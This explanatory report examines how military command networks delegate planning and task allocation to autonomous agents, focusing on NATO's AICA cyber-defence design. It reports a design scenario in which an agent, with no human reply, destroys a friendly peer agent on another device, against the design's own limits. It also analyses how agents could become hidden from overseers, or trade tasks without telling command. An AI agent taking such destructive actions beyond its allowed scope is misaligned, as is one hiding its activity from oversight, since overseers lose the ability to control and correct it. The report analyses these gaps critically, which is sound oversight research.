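# Delegating joint planning and task allocation to autonomous agents in military command networks: oversight, discoverability and accountability

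## Agents, command networks and what delegation means

Several armed forces are building software that can plan and coordinate military action once a human commander has set the goal. This software is made up of agents. An agent is a program, or a machine run by a program, that senses its situation, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without step-by-step instruction. A drone can be an agent, and so can a program on a headquarters server. Agents that share a network can agree on a joint plan, in which each agent's part depends on what the others do, and then divide the tasks among themselves, which engineers call task allocation.

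All this happens within command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. Armies have always handed parts of both to subordinates, who until recently were all human.

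### From commander to unit

Commanders usually direct soldiers through subordinate units rather than one by one. A higher headquarters assigns a mission, and the commander decides what the unit must achieve and tells the staff, the officers responsible for intelligence, supply, movement and timing. The staff develops one or more courses of action (COAs), which are proposed ways to carry out the mission. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into an order with a task for each subordinate unit. Each subordinate commander then repeats the process on a smaller scale.

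The US Army's version of this procedure has seven steps and is slow. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, three officers from a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division described using AI tools in the procedure during an exercise in Louisiana. One tool turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a draft order within half an hour, but a complete order still took roughly twenty-three hours.

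Military orders include a statement of the commander's intent, which is meant to remain useful after events overtake the plan, as they do with most plans. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as a concise statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. It lets subordinates act without further orders when things go wrong, and it sets the limits of their initiative. Commanders write it themselves, in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, issued dozens of orders during the Second World War and drafted only the intent himself.

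The manual reprints an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and push as far as possible into enemy country, and said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Grant delegated the planning on the condition that Sherman send him the plan as early as he could. Sherman's reply, dated six days after Grant's letter, set out his plan and restated the purpose in his own words, including the need to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

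Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use that authority, and the commander remains accountable for those subordinates.

### When agents do the planning

Software agents entered this chain as advisers. In March 1999 the US Marine Corps ran an urban-warfare experiment in California using a system described in *IMMACCS* (Pohl, Wood and Pohl, 2000). The system's agents made suggestions about weapon selection, resupply and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force), but Marines made the decisions. Users could ask an agent to explain its suggestions.

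In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018), then at the US Army Research Laboratory, expected that in the years 2035 to 2050 agents would write the plans for robotic scouts and vehicles and manage a fast battle with limited guidance from people. Direct human control over such agents would become impossible, or would be limited to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action.

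Present systems lie between the two. Kott's laboratory now has a research tool, COA-GPT, that generates and compares options for human planners. Its programme manager says the aim is to equip soldiers with AI, not to replace them, in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In July 2026 the Army announced that it was ready to roll out a new command system across the force. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the system lets every level, from the individual soldier to the corps, run AI applications.

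The main argument for delegating more to agents is speed. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the American staff system to a Napoleonic model about 200 years old and judges it too slow and too vulnerable for a war with China. It recommends smaller staffs built around agents, which could cut the time decisions take from days to minutes.

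Officers who plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance also catch contradictions by talking to one another. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that gives those three jobs to three subordinate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines and different positions for the same troops. The clash appears only when the system combines them, and the conversations that might have caught it earlier no longer take place. In another of their scenarios, an agent reorders priorities across several headquarters. It may have done so because the intelligence changed or because it misread the commander's intent, but the commander sees the same output either way. In this case, authority has passed to the software without anyone deciding that it should. These scenarios are invented, and Richard and colleagues ran no trial to find out how often such failures occur.

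Agents also have to find out about one another before they can plan together, through a procedure called discovery. Anyone who can hide an agent from its peers can shape the plan without giving an order.

### Four decisions, and a convoy

"Delegating to machines" runs together four decisions that a commander can give away separately:

1. Choosing the goal: what the force is to achieve, and within what limits.
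2. Making the plan: which steps, in what order, at what time.
3. Assigning the tasks: which unit or agent takes which step.
4. Carrying out the act: firing, jamming, deleting a file, turning a column of trucks around.

A human can set the goal and approve every shot, yet still lose control of the decisions in between. Suppose twelve supply trucks must travel forty kilometres with three drones to protect them. A captain sets the goal: the trucks reach the depot by dusk, and no drone fires without the captain's approval. All three drones carry cameras, and one also carries a missile. The drones agree that the first will scout ahead, the second will circle over the trucks and the armed one will stay behind them. Ten minutes into the journey, the scout finds parked vehicles near a bridge, and the drones send the second one forward to help look. Then a pickup turns out of a side road towards the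 convoy. Only the armed drone is close enough to see it, from behind and at a bad angle. The captain's screen shows a moving vehicle 600 metres from the trucks and a request to fire, which the captain has twenty seconds to answer.

Nothing has malfunctioned, and the captain still sets the goal and decides whether to fire. But the drones decided between them not to keep a second camera overhead, and nobody consulted the captain two minutes earlier, when halting the trucks would have had almost no downside. Refusing to fire now means risking a truck and its crew on a guess about the pickup.

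The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are formally the same kind of change, so a tester who samples one of each kind could check the first and never look at the second.

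### Three forms of oversight

Human oversight means that a person can understand what agents are doing, can intervene in time and is answerable for the outcome. Militaries usually have a person approve each action, supervise with the power to veto, or set limits in advance. All three arrangements require time, information and authority, but at different moments.

With a "human in the loop", the agent proposes each act and a person must approve it before anything happens. The phrase has several origins; *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the duty to authorise consequential actions to the debate over autonomous weapons. The approver needs time to examine every request, some information from outside the system making it, and real freedom to refuse. The usual problem is the volume of requests. Richard and colleagues point out that when a system reallocates units continuously,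 the software sets the number of requests, so officers have least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. Once they approve nearly everything, the system is in effect deciding. Richard and colleagues would have headquarters count the refusals and record the reasons, which is a crude but measurable check. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the stricter view that routine approval provides no oversight at all. That may be slightly too strong, since even a careless approval identifies who authorised the act, but it does little to protect the people the act could harm.

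Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", agents act unless a person stops them. In Baum and Laux's definition (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026), the system by default reaches its decisions without the person, who can prevent, modify or override them. They argue that a supervisor who watches and deliberately does nothing still contributes, because the supervisor would have vetoed a bad decision. That holds only if the supervisor would have noticed it, and the human-factors research that Richard and colleagues review gives reason for doubt. More automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. How well they take over depends heavily on how much time they have, often more than on their experience.

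The supervisor also needs a working channel. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a loop that carries control from one that carries only information, a difference that the phrase "on the loop" tends to blur. A supervisor who receives updates but cannot stop the agents is in the loop only in the way a colleague copied on an email is. An enemy who jams the radio link can leave a supervisor with information but no control, or with neither.

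Limits set in advance move the human work to before the mission, when there is time for it. A commander fixes the permitted types of target, the area and the hours, and the agents operate within those limits. The commander therefore has to foresee how the agents will behave in every situation they may meet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, examines this problem for weapons that select and strike targets on their own. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its activity. This judgement is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Authority in this form means that the agents cannot step outside the limits, including by rearranging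 one another's tasks. The captain could have saved the second camera by ordering one drone to stay over the trucks at all times, but would have had to think of that order that morning.

In practice, militaries combine the forms. The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons now in use operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

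### What the law asks, and of whom

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, imposes three duties that bear on the cases. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack oblige them to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm excessive. The captain therefore has to ask whether the pickup belongs to a farmer, who is standing near it, and whether another camera could take a look first. These duties bind states and people, not software, and the ICRC is explicit that the humans who use a weapon system have to comply with the law, however sophisticated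 the system is.

The treaty text on precautions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If agents made the plan, no human has obviously planned the attack. The ICRC argues that a human always decides to launch it, so the duty stays with commanders and users. However, its paper excludes decision-support software and autonomy in functions other than selecting and striking targets. The captain in the convoy example lost the second camera during planning and task allocation, much of which therefore falls outside the paper's analysis.

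*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes another way to keep people answerable, which is to fit machine agents into the existing philosophy of mission command. Accountability would rest on the military unit as a team, through shared controls and norms, rather than on one person's ability to override a robot. This is attractive because armies already delegate this way, without anyone having to watch every move. But according to the U.S. Army's manual, such delegation depends on trust that people build through shared experience and by judging one another's character, and a commander cannot build trust in a drone that way. Spreading accountability over a unit might also leave no one in particular to answer, which is the worry behind the term "responsibility gap".

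Three questions therefore apply to every case, from a warship's crew in the Persian Gulf in 1988 to drone swarms over Ukraine:

- What did people delegate? The answer names which of the four decisions went to a machine, and whether anyone chose to send it there.
- What could a human see and stop? A veto on paper counts for little if the operator had ten seconds, a misleading display or no working link.
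- Who answered for it? That may be a commander, an operator, a manufacturer or a state, and sometimes it is nobody.

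## NATO's design for cyber-defence agents and the power to hide them

From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group worked on software agents to defend the computers inside military vehicles, ships and drones. The group called its design the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. The agents are designed to find one another on a network, agree on a joint plan and divide the tasks. The command-and-control (C2) node can also make them undiscoverable to one another, though the group's 154-page report mentions this power in only one sentence.

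### A defender inside each vehicle

Kott, Théron and colleagues published a first version of the design in March 2018 and a major revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, in September 2019. The eleven authors' affiliations included the US Army Research Laboratory, the French defence company Thales, NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn and several European universities. Their findings are not official US Army policy. A reference architecture is a template that describes the parts a system needs and how they fit together, so that others can build it. NATO countries buy their own software, and the group hoped that a common template would let one country's agents work with another's.

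The group assumed that enemy malware will get into NATO's networks. In a conventional defence, sensors report an intrusion to a centre where human experts deal with it. In battle, jamming or radio silence can cut a vehicle off from those experts. Its crew is unlikely to have the skill or the time to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew. The agent therefore has to detect the malware, plan a response and carry it out, which may mean deleting software on a friendly computer. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent could break the computer it is defending, but they would weigh that risk against the death and destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

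In one example, a vehicle is in combat when its agent detects an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent lists its possible actions: do nothing, shut down a radio, or shut down the vehicle's entire computer system. For each action, it predicts what could follow and what it could do next, building a tree of possible futures. Shutting down the radio, for instance, might lead to a weapon malfunction. The agent compares these futures with its goals, such as keeping the crew safe or completing the mission. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans it finds. The example has no step where a person approves the choice.

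The design requires that a human controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit". Kott and colleagues recognise that poor communications would often prevent this.

### Prototypes since 2019

Release 2.0 reported that no such agent was known to have been built. Its roadmap had three phases, lasting eight or nine years in total. It began with planning and executing actions on a small device, moved on to learning, and ended with collaboration between agents, interaction with humans and trustworthiness.

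An international working group then took up the design. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes the prototype the group built in 2021 from open-source components. The prototype could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action in a narrow range of scenarios. It had no automated reasoning yet, and its builders worried that running so many components at once would strain a small computer such as a drone's.

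NATO tested a prototype agent in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition, its annual cyber-defence exercise in Estonia. Six teams each had to run the network and electricity supply of an imaginary military base while attacking the others. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers gave the prototype to three teams chosen at random. Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that developed it, says the software learned about the network and advised its users on what to do next. All six teams kept the power on, so that result cannot show whether the agent helped, and three teams in each group would have been too few to prove much. The trial showed that the automated responses and the interaction with operators needed more work.

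Kott's book *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023) collects the research. One chapter covers collaboration and negotiation and includes a simulation of several agents that navigate and communicate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of work on agents that learn by trial and error, still presents the AICA architecture as a template and describes a variant in which one master agent makes the decisions.

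*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing AICA designs for putting no formal limits on how an agent investigates a suspected attack. An enemy who creates enough ambiguity might therefore provoke the agents into disabling the network they are supposed to protect. The paper proposes a framework that confines agents to valid sequences of investigative steps. It also treats accurate detection and reliable response as separate abilities, so a good detection score is no evidence that an agent will respond reliably.

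These are all prototypes and research proposals, and none describes an armed force that has put AICA into service, but governments are preparing to use agents of this kind. Just Security reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 includes a pledge to adopt agentic AI quickly for network defence. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a 2026 research agenda, describes agents that are already in use outside the laboratory, for both attack and defence, and that complicate oversight. In May 2026, after a wargame, US Army Cyber Command still had to work out how much risk to accept from agents. The command's General Eubank told reporters that he had written down 19 lessons, none of them a product, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

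### How agents meet, ask and bargain

Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini, of Sapienza University in Rome, wrote the collaboration chapter of Release 2.0. In their model, every agent must be able to do its job alone, and it works with others to extend what it can detect, plan or carry out. Kott, who chaired the group, expected agents to operate alone in most cases because the enemy would be jamming or watching their communications.

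Another chapter gives an example of how agents benefit from sharing information. Malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment and searches for other systems to infect. The agent in the vehicle's management system notices the search and alerts the vehicle's other agents. The malware still gets into the system that handles battlefield information, where a second agent spots a changed file. By the time the malware reaches the radios, the agent there has received two warnings and refuses any change of settings without special permission. The agents then isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

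Agents that have never met need a procedure before they can help one another like this. Dushku and Mancini describe one that runs as follows:

1. Discovery: an agent learns that another agent is on the network.
2. Name discovery: it retrieves the other agent's name, which follows a scheme that friendly forces share.
3. Authentication: the two agents use cryptographic keys to check each other's identity.
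4. Exchange of services and capacities: each agent declares what it can do and how much memory, storage and processor capacity it has. Each stores the other's answers.
5. Negotiation: one agent requests help, and the other accepts, rejects or proposes something else.
6. Agreement: the agents register the terms.
7. Plan update: the agent that asked for help changes its next action to fit the agreement.

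Names and keys are meant to prevent a Sybil attack, in which an enemy adds agents with false identities to the network to influence the joint plan. Friendly forces would install some of the keys in advance.

The agents use the capacities to divide the work. An agent starts to negotiate if a planned action needs more resources than it has or would affect the common plan. It searches its stored answers for agents that meet the requirements and sends them a request. Suppose an agent needs 4 gigabytes of free memory to analyse a suspicious program but has only 1, and its records show three neighbours with 2, 6 and 8 gigabytes free. It can rule out the neighbour with 2, but it has no rule for choosing between the other two. Dushku and Mancini call this kind of reasoning crucial and leave its details to later work. The agents also report their own capacities, so an enemy in control of an agent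 that still passes authentication could declare plenty of spare capacity to attract tasks.

An agent may refuse a request from another agent. In one example, agent A is taking too long over an action and asks agent B, which has the capacity, to perform it. B may start at once, finish its own plan first, or refuse. In another, A discovers that a service running on its computer is malicious and warns B, which runs the same service. B may stop the service immediately, stop it after completing its current plan, ignore the warning, or agree to stop it if A takes over one of B's tasks.

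In this last answer, two machines make a small trade of military tasks. If the agents are on different vehicles, a job that a commander expected one vehicle to do has moved to the other. The sequence includes no message about the trade to the C2 node or to a person. It also specifies no further step for A if B ignores the warning and keeps running malicious software. A human lieutenant would contact someone at that point, while an agent that follows the design can ask the C2 node and decides locally if it gets no answer.

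Much of the procedure is still an outline. Kott and colleagues had not yet studied how a group of agents would divide up a larger plan or revise one already under way. They mention that some agents might need "tactical superiority" over others but do not develop the idea. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, a companion paper by Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), also leaves open how tasks would be assigned. Release 2.0 does not specify how agents would negotiate or discover one another either, so the group had yet to design the discovery mechanism to which the power to hide agents would apply.

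### Making an agent undiscoverable

Section 8.2.1 of Release 2.0 covers how agents discover each other. Normally, when a new agent joins the network, others detect it and they can begin to collaborate. Dushku and Mancini add two exceptions. Under "high-risk conditions" an agent can choose whether to be discoverable. During severe attacks on the battlefield, the C2 unit can make agents "undiscoverable from other agents".

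An agent that hides itself withdraws from collaboration in response to its own situation. The C2 unit can also hide an agent that has detected no problem, and it can hide many agents at once. In both cases, other agents lose a possible partner, because they negotiate only with agents visible to them.

Dushku and Mancini do not say why agents may need to be hidden, but the rest of the design suggests a reason. Enemy malware will try to find and destroy the agents. If it captures one, it can use that agent's place in the network to discover the others. Each agent that answers reveals its presence and name, and may also list its services and capacity. Making the healthy agents undiscoverable keeps the captured one from getting a list of targets or drawing the others into a false plan.

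Expelling the captured agent would be simpler, but the defenders may not know which one it is. If the captain's twelve trucks each carried an agent and malware had taken over one agent, the C2 node might detect the attack long before it identified the truck. Hiding all twelve agents from one another makes sense as a temporary measure because it would limit the damage in the meantime.

Hiding the agents also deprives the healthy ones of each other's help during a severe attack, when they are most likely to need it. An enemy might want this result. If a convincing imitation of a severe attack can make the C2 node hide the agents, the enemy can break up their cooperation without capturing any of them. The warning in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* about self-inflicted damage applies here, although that paper does not discuss discovery.

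### Hidden from the enemy, from peers or from overseers

An agent can be hidden from three different audiences, and the word "stealth" easily covers all of them.

Hiding from the enemy is a basic requirement of the design. Kott and colleagues define stealth as the agent's ability to minimise the probability that enemy malware will detect its presence and activity. Agents may use decoys and camouflage, and they may communicate through covert channels, which the enemy is unlikely to notice. Few people would object to this kind of ordinary military concealment, which hides soldiers from the enemy but still leaves them on their own unit's roll.

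Under section 8.2.1, the C2 unit hides an agent from its peers. The agent's commander may still see it, while friendly agents plan as if it did not exist. Theron and colleagues require a trustworthy agent not to deceive other agents or human operators. Whether hiding breaks that rule is debatable. An agent that fails to answer has made no false statement, but its peers plan with a false picture of the forces available, as the C2 unit intended.

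Hiding an agent from its overseers would be far more serious than hiding it from other agents, because people cannot supervise or stop an agent they do not know is active. Nothing in Release 2.0 authorises this, and the most likely reading is that an agent hidden from its peers stays visible to command. The text says the C2 unit hides agents from "other agents" and does not mention people. Agents must report data on request so that a controller can judge whether they are trustworthy, and one appendix makes the C2 node responsible for tracking all friendly agents.

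However, the design does not guarantee this. An agent can choose whether to be discoverable "in the network", with no exception for the C2 node. The line between peers and overseers is also unclear, because the controller may be a human or an automated C2 node. In the example of the parked vehicle, an AICA in the central C2 system sends questions to the agents on board, so it is both an overseer and one of the "other agents". An order to hide the vehicle's agents from other agents could also hide them from command if a programmer took it literally.

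Hiding from the enemy can accidentally have the same effect. Malware may notice when an agent reads data from the computer, so the chapter on sensing recommends that an agent that needs stealth take readings only when necessary. The chapter acknowledges that such an agent can cut itself off from outside orders. A covert channel creates a similar problem, since a human monitoring the network may be no more likely than the enemy to notice it. Overseers would need their own way to read the traffic, or at least to know that it exists.

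Humans may lack oversight even when agents are fully visible to the C2 node. An automated node could hide an agent and keep tracking it without alerting anyone, and a person who does receive the information may struggle to use it. Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cyber C2* that cyberspace is so varied, fast and easy to change that commanders have trouble understanding or influencing events there. Their argument is about cyberspace in general and does not assume that anything is deliberately hidden.

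### What the design leaves unspecified

Release 2.0 gives the C2 unit the power to hide agents but does not assign that power to a person or rank. As the unit can be automated, software might give the order. The collaboration services, which include discovery, are supposed to rely on security credentials built into each agent's hardware. Those credentials could prove that the order came from the C2 node, but not that a human made the decision or had the authority to make it. The group also set no threshold for a "severe" attack, and no rule settles whether the agent or the C2 unit prevails if they disagree about hiding the agent.

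The design also sets no time limit on an order to hide. The order could lapse after ten minutes, when the attack ends, or only when someone cancels it. Relying on cancellation is risky because the design assumes that communications will fail. A C2 node could hide an agent, lose contact with it and be unable to reverse the order.

Hiding an agent also complicates the tasks it has already agreed to do. Suppose the agent on truck four has agreed to analyse a file for truck nine, and the C2 node then makes it undiscoverable. Truck nine's agent still has the stored details and the registered agreement. Hidden agents might keep their existing partners and refuse only new ones, much as a Bluetooth headset that has left pairing mode no longer appears in searches but still plays music from a phone it is already paired with. That would preserve the agreed tasks, but it would give no protection if the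 captured agent was one of those partners. If hiding ends all contact instead, truck nine's agent will wait for a reply that never comes. Dushku and Mancini do not choose between these versions, and they include no duty to hand over unfinished work or to warn a partner.

The design has places where an order to change agents' discoverability could be recorded. Each agent keeps a history of its situation and of defensive actions, and the agreement function registers the terms of each deal. But no requirement calls for a record of who ordered a change, when, why and for which agents. This gap matters most for accountability. Suppose truck nine's computer fails because no other agent came to its aid. An investigator would need to know whether the other agents were out of radio range, whether they received the request and refused, or whether command had hidden them. These could all look the same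 from truck nine's side. If the cause was an order, the investigator would also need to know who gave it.

Finally, Release 2.0 has no procedure for an agent's return. A returning agent might go through discovery and authentication again. That would confirm its identity, but its peers would also need to check whether malware had infected it while it was away and whether their old agreements with it still held. They may also have given its tasks to other agents, so two agents could carry out the same step or undo each other's work.

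Most of these gaps are understandable in a research document with a roadmap that leaves collaboration to the last phase. Engineers could close several of them with a few lines of specification, such as an expiry time and a compulsory log entry. The question of authority is harder because armies would have to settle it before engineers could implement the answer.

### Trust, friend or foe, and overruling an agent

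Kott and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsolved. Their table of research challenges covers every part of the agent, and several entries directly concern hiding.

One open problem is how agents should discover and identify one another as friend or foe, "with/without an agents directory". Such a directory would be a registry, an authoritative list of permitted agents. Without one, it is hard for an agent to tell whether a missing friend has been hidden by command or destroyed, or whether an unlisted agent is a friend or an intruder. A directory would give defenders a list to check against, but it would also be worth stealing. The group also lists changes in a swarm's membership as an open problem, including new arrivals, defectors and agents that lose their connection. An agent that suddenly becomes undiscoverable could look to its peers like a defector or an agent that has lost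 its connection.

Trust between agents is another entry, and an appendix by Dushku and Mancini explains why cryptography alone does not provide it. A security chip can check an agent's software when the computer starts, but it will miss later tampering. Agents could also give one another reputation scores based on observed behaviour, but when an agent hides, its peers have no behaviour to observe and its score goes out of date. If agents learn from one another, a captured agent could share misleading information that leaves the others more exposed to attack.

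The table also includes the question of how and why to overrule autonomous agents' goals in specified circumstances. This is more pressing because, in one version of the design, the agents keep learning during a mission, and their goals and policies adapt as the situation develops. Kott and colleagues regard it as an open question how far to allow this, and suggest building legal and ethical limits into the learning function. They also list a need for alerts when an agent departs from its goals. An alert or an overruling order works only if the agent and its controller can communicate, which concealment and jamming both make less likely.

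## The design's own 28-second scenario, in which no human decides

An appendix to Release 2.0, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", gives a worked example of an agent that cannot reach its controller. The appendix is an excerpt from a journal article, *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019). In those 28 seconds, the agent contains a suspected intruder and then removes a friendly agent, and no person takes part in either decision.

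The agent, Blue-17, has two peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23. Each of the three defends the friendly device on which a human operator installed it, such as an Android phone. A command node, Blue-C2, directs them when communications allow. The enemy is disrupting those communications and has sent a malware agent, Red-35, to Blue-17's device.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 monitors network traffic and scans its device's logs |
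| 0.1 | Red-35 gets into the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 | Red-35 starts work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply from command, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 | Blue-17 has heard nothing and stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
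| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

De Lucia and colleagues say the times are illustrative and do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software. A real agent might wait three minutes for command where Blue-17 waits three seconds. The order of the steps matters more than the timing. Blue-17 first tries to reach command, then tries its peers, and then acts alone. The researchers classify it as fully autonomous because of the "lack of human intervention at any point".

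Blue-17 treats Red-35, a suspected enemy, more carefully than Blue-23, a friendly agent it suspects of being compromised. It asks for verification before it acts against Red-35. When no answer comes, it is still unsure of its assessment, so it isolates Red-35 in a honeypot, a decoy system where a defender can watch an intruder. Red-35 could be released if it proved to be a harmless program. Blue-17 consults nobody about Blue-23, although it has already isolated Red-35 by then. At 23 seconds it concludes that Blue-23 "may be compromised", and in the description of the next step it "has discovered" this, although there is no new evidence.

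Removing Blue-23 breaks one of the design's rules. Kott and colleagues allow an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides, and Blue-23 resides on another device. The scenario began as a separate article, which may explain the contradiction. A developer working from Release 2.0 would still find both the rule and an example that breaks it.

### When command does not reply

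Blue-17 follows a rule in section 8.4 of Release 2.0 for situations that need a decision from the C2 node. For example, an agent may ask whether to delete an application that behaves suspiciously in a sandbox, an isolated area for testing software. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order and answers "will do" or explains why it cannot. It then makes a plan, executes it and reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself.

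The same deletion therefore needs command's approval only when the radio works. An enemy can transfer this authority to the agent by jamming the link. The authentication check would reject a forged order, but it does not protect against jamming, because a missing reply contains nothing to authenticate. The agent also cannot tell whether command is out of contact or an officer is still deciding. Developers could easily let the officer reply with a request for more time, but Section 8.4 does not mention this option.

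The rule sets no minimum wait. In the scenario, command has 2.78 seconds before Blue-17 turns to its peers. In that time the request has to cross a disrupted network in fragments, somebody at headquarters has to notice it and judge a threat on a device they cannot see, and the answer has to travel back. Most adults read about four words a second, so 2.78 seconds is enough to read about eleven words, with no time left to consider them. Even if command had until Blue-17 stops waiting for anyone, at 10 seconds, a person would have less time than the captain in the convoy example had. Only an automated C2 node could reliably meet such a deadline.

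Whoever sets the timer decides how much authority humans keep when contact is lost. What the agent does when time runs out is a separate choice. It could do nothing, take only steps that a person can later undo, or do whatever it judges best. Section 8.4 allows the last option and does not discuss the other two.

The rule also requires less reporting when command is silent, because only an agent that received an order must send back the result. De Lucia and colleagues propose that agents store information about attacks and outcomes and upload it once communications improve, mainly so that other agents can learn from it. An investigator could also use those records. But Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a fresh agent, and no step saves Blue-23's history first, so the best evidence of whether Blue-23 was really compromised could be lost.

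If Blue-C2 had ordered the agents to become undiscoverable to one another when the attack began, Blue-17 might have had no peers to ask at 3 seconds and would have acted alone sooner, shortening the sequence further.

### The evidence against Blue-23

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether it changed on the way. The check fails if an enemy has tampered with the message, but also if radio interference has damaged it. The strength of the evidence against Blue-23 therefore depends on how often messages from uncompromised agents fail the check. De Lucia and colleagues give no figures for this, so the numbers here are invented.

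Suppose that 1% of peers are compromised, that 90% of compromised peers send invalid signatures, and that 5% of sound peers do so because of jamming. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a peer with an invalid signature is compromised:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

Counting agents gives the same answer. Of 10,000 peers, 100 are compromised, and 90 of those send an invalid signature. Of the 9,900 uncompromised peers, 495 also send one. Only 90 of the 585 invalid signatures therefore come from compromised agents, so if Blue-17 removed every peer that sent one, it would be wrong about five times in six.

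The result depends heavily on the assumed rates of compromise and message damage. Malware has already reached Blue-17's device, so it may well have reached the neighbours. If 10% of peers are compromised, the chance that an invalid signature comes from a compromised peer rises to 67%. If 1% are compromised but heavier jamming damages 20% of the messages from uncompromised peers, the chance falls to about 4%. An invalid signature is therefore weakest as evidence of compromise under heavy jamming, when command is also least likely to answer.

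The 90% figure is probably too high. Malware that controls an agent may also control its keys, and could then sign messages correctly. An invalid signature might instead come from an outsider impersonating Blue-23, in which case Blue-17 would destroy an uncompromised agent because of a message Blue-23 never sent.

Blue-17 could have asked Blue-23 to send its reply again. If failures were independent, two invalid signatures in a row would raise the chance of compromise from 15% to 77%. Jamming tends to persist, so the actual increase would be smaller, but the request would take only a few seconds. Blue-17 could also have tried to contact command again, but the scenario includes neither step.

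Even at a 15% chance that the agent is compromised, acting makes sense if leaving a compromised agent in place would do at least 5.5 times as much harm as removing a sound one. A brief quarantine could easily meet that condition, because a captured agent might damage a whole network, while quarantining a sound one would leave its device unprotected for only 0.3 seconds before the new copy arrived. Destroying the agent is harder to justify because it also destroys evidence and any work the agent had agreed to do for others. De Lucia and colleagues list "quarantine or destroy" as one step, but the two actions need different thresholds.

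### Safeguards, tried on the scenario

De Lucia and colleagues propose several limits on their agents, the first of which is a confidence requirement. A fully autonomous agent must be highly confident that it has detected an attack and chosen the right response, since a false alarm could cut off communications that a mission needs. A semi-autonomous agent could defer to a human analyst when its confidence is low or moderate. In practice, deferring means contacting the C2 node and waiting. Blue-17 contacted command about Red-35, got no answer and acted while still uncertain. A confidence threshold restrains an agent only if the agent must not act below it, even when nobody replies.

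They also suggest that a certain number of nodes should consent before an agent copies itself to a new device, so that one faulty agent could not spread unchecked. In this scenario, that rule would probably have stopped the copy, because Blue-17 had no working contact with Blue-19, and Blue-23 was the suspect. Blue-23 would still have been removed, since the rule covers only copying, and the device would have been left with no defender. Requiring consent for removals as well would fix this, but then agents isolated by jamming could not remove a peer that the enemy really had captured.

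Boundary rules would make an agent delete itself, or have others remove it, if it ended up outside its intended network. De Lucia and colleagues have in mind the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet, and Stuxnet, the sabotage program that spread beyond the Iranian nuclear plant it was built to attack. Boundary rules would not have restrained Blue-17, which stayed inside the friendly network throughout. De Lucia and colleagues acknowledge that the combined effect of these controls on copying needs more research.

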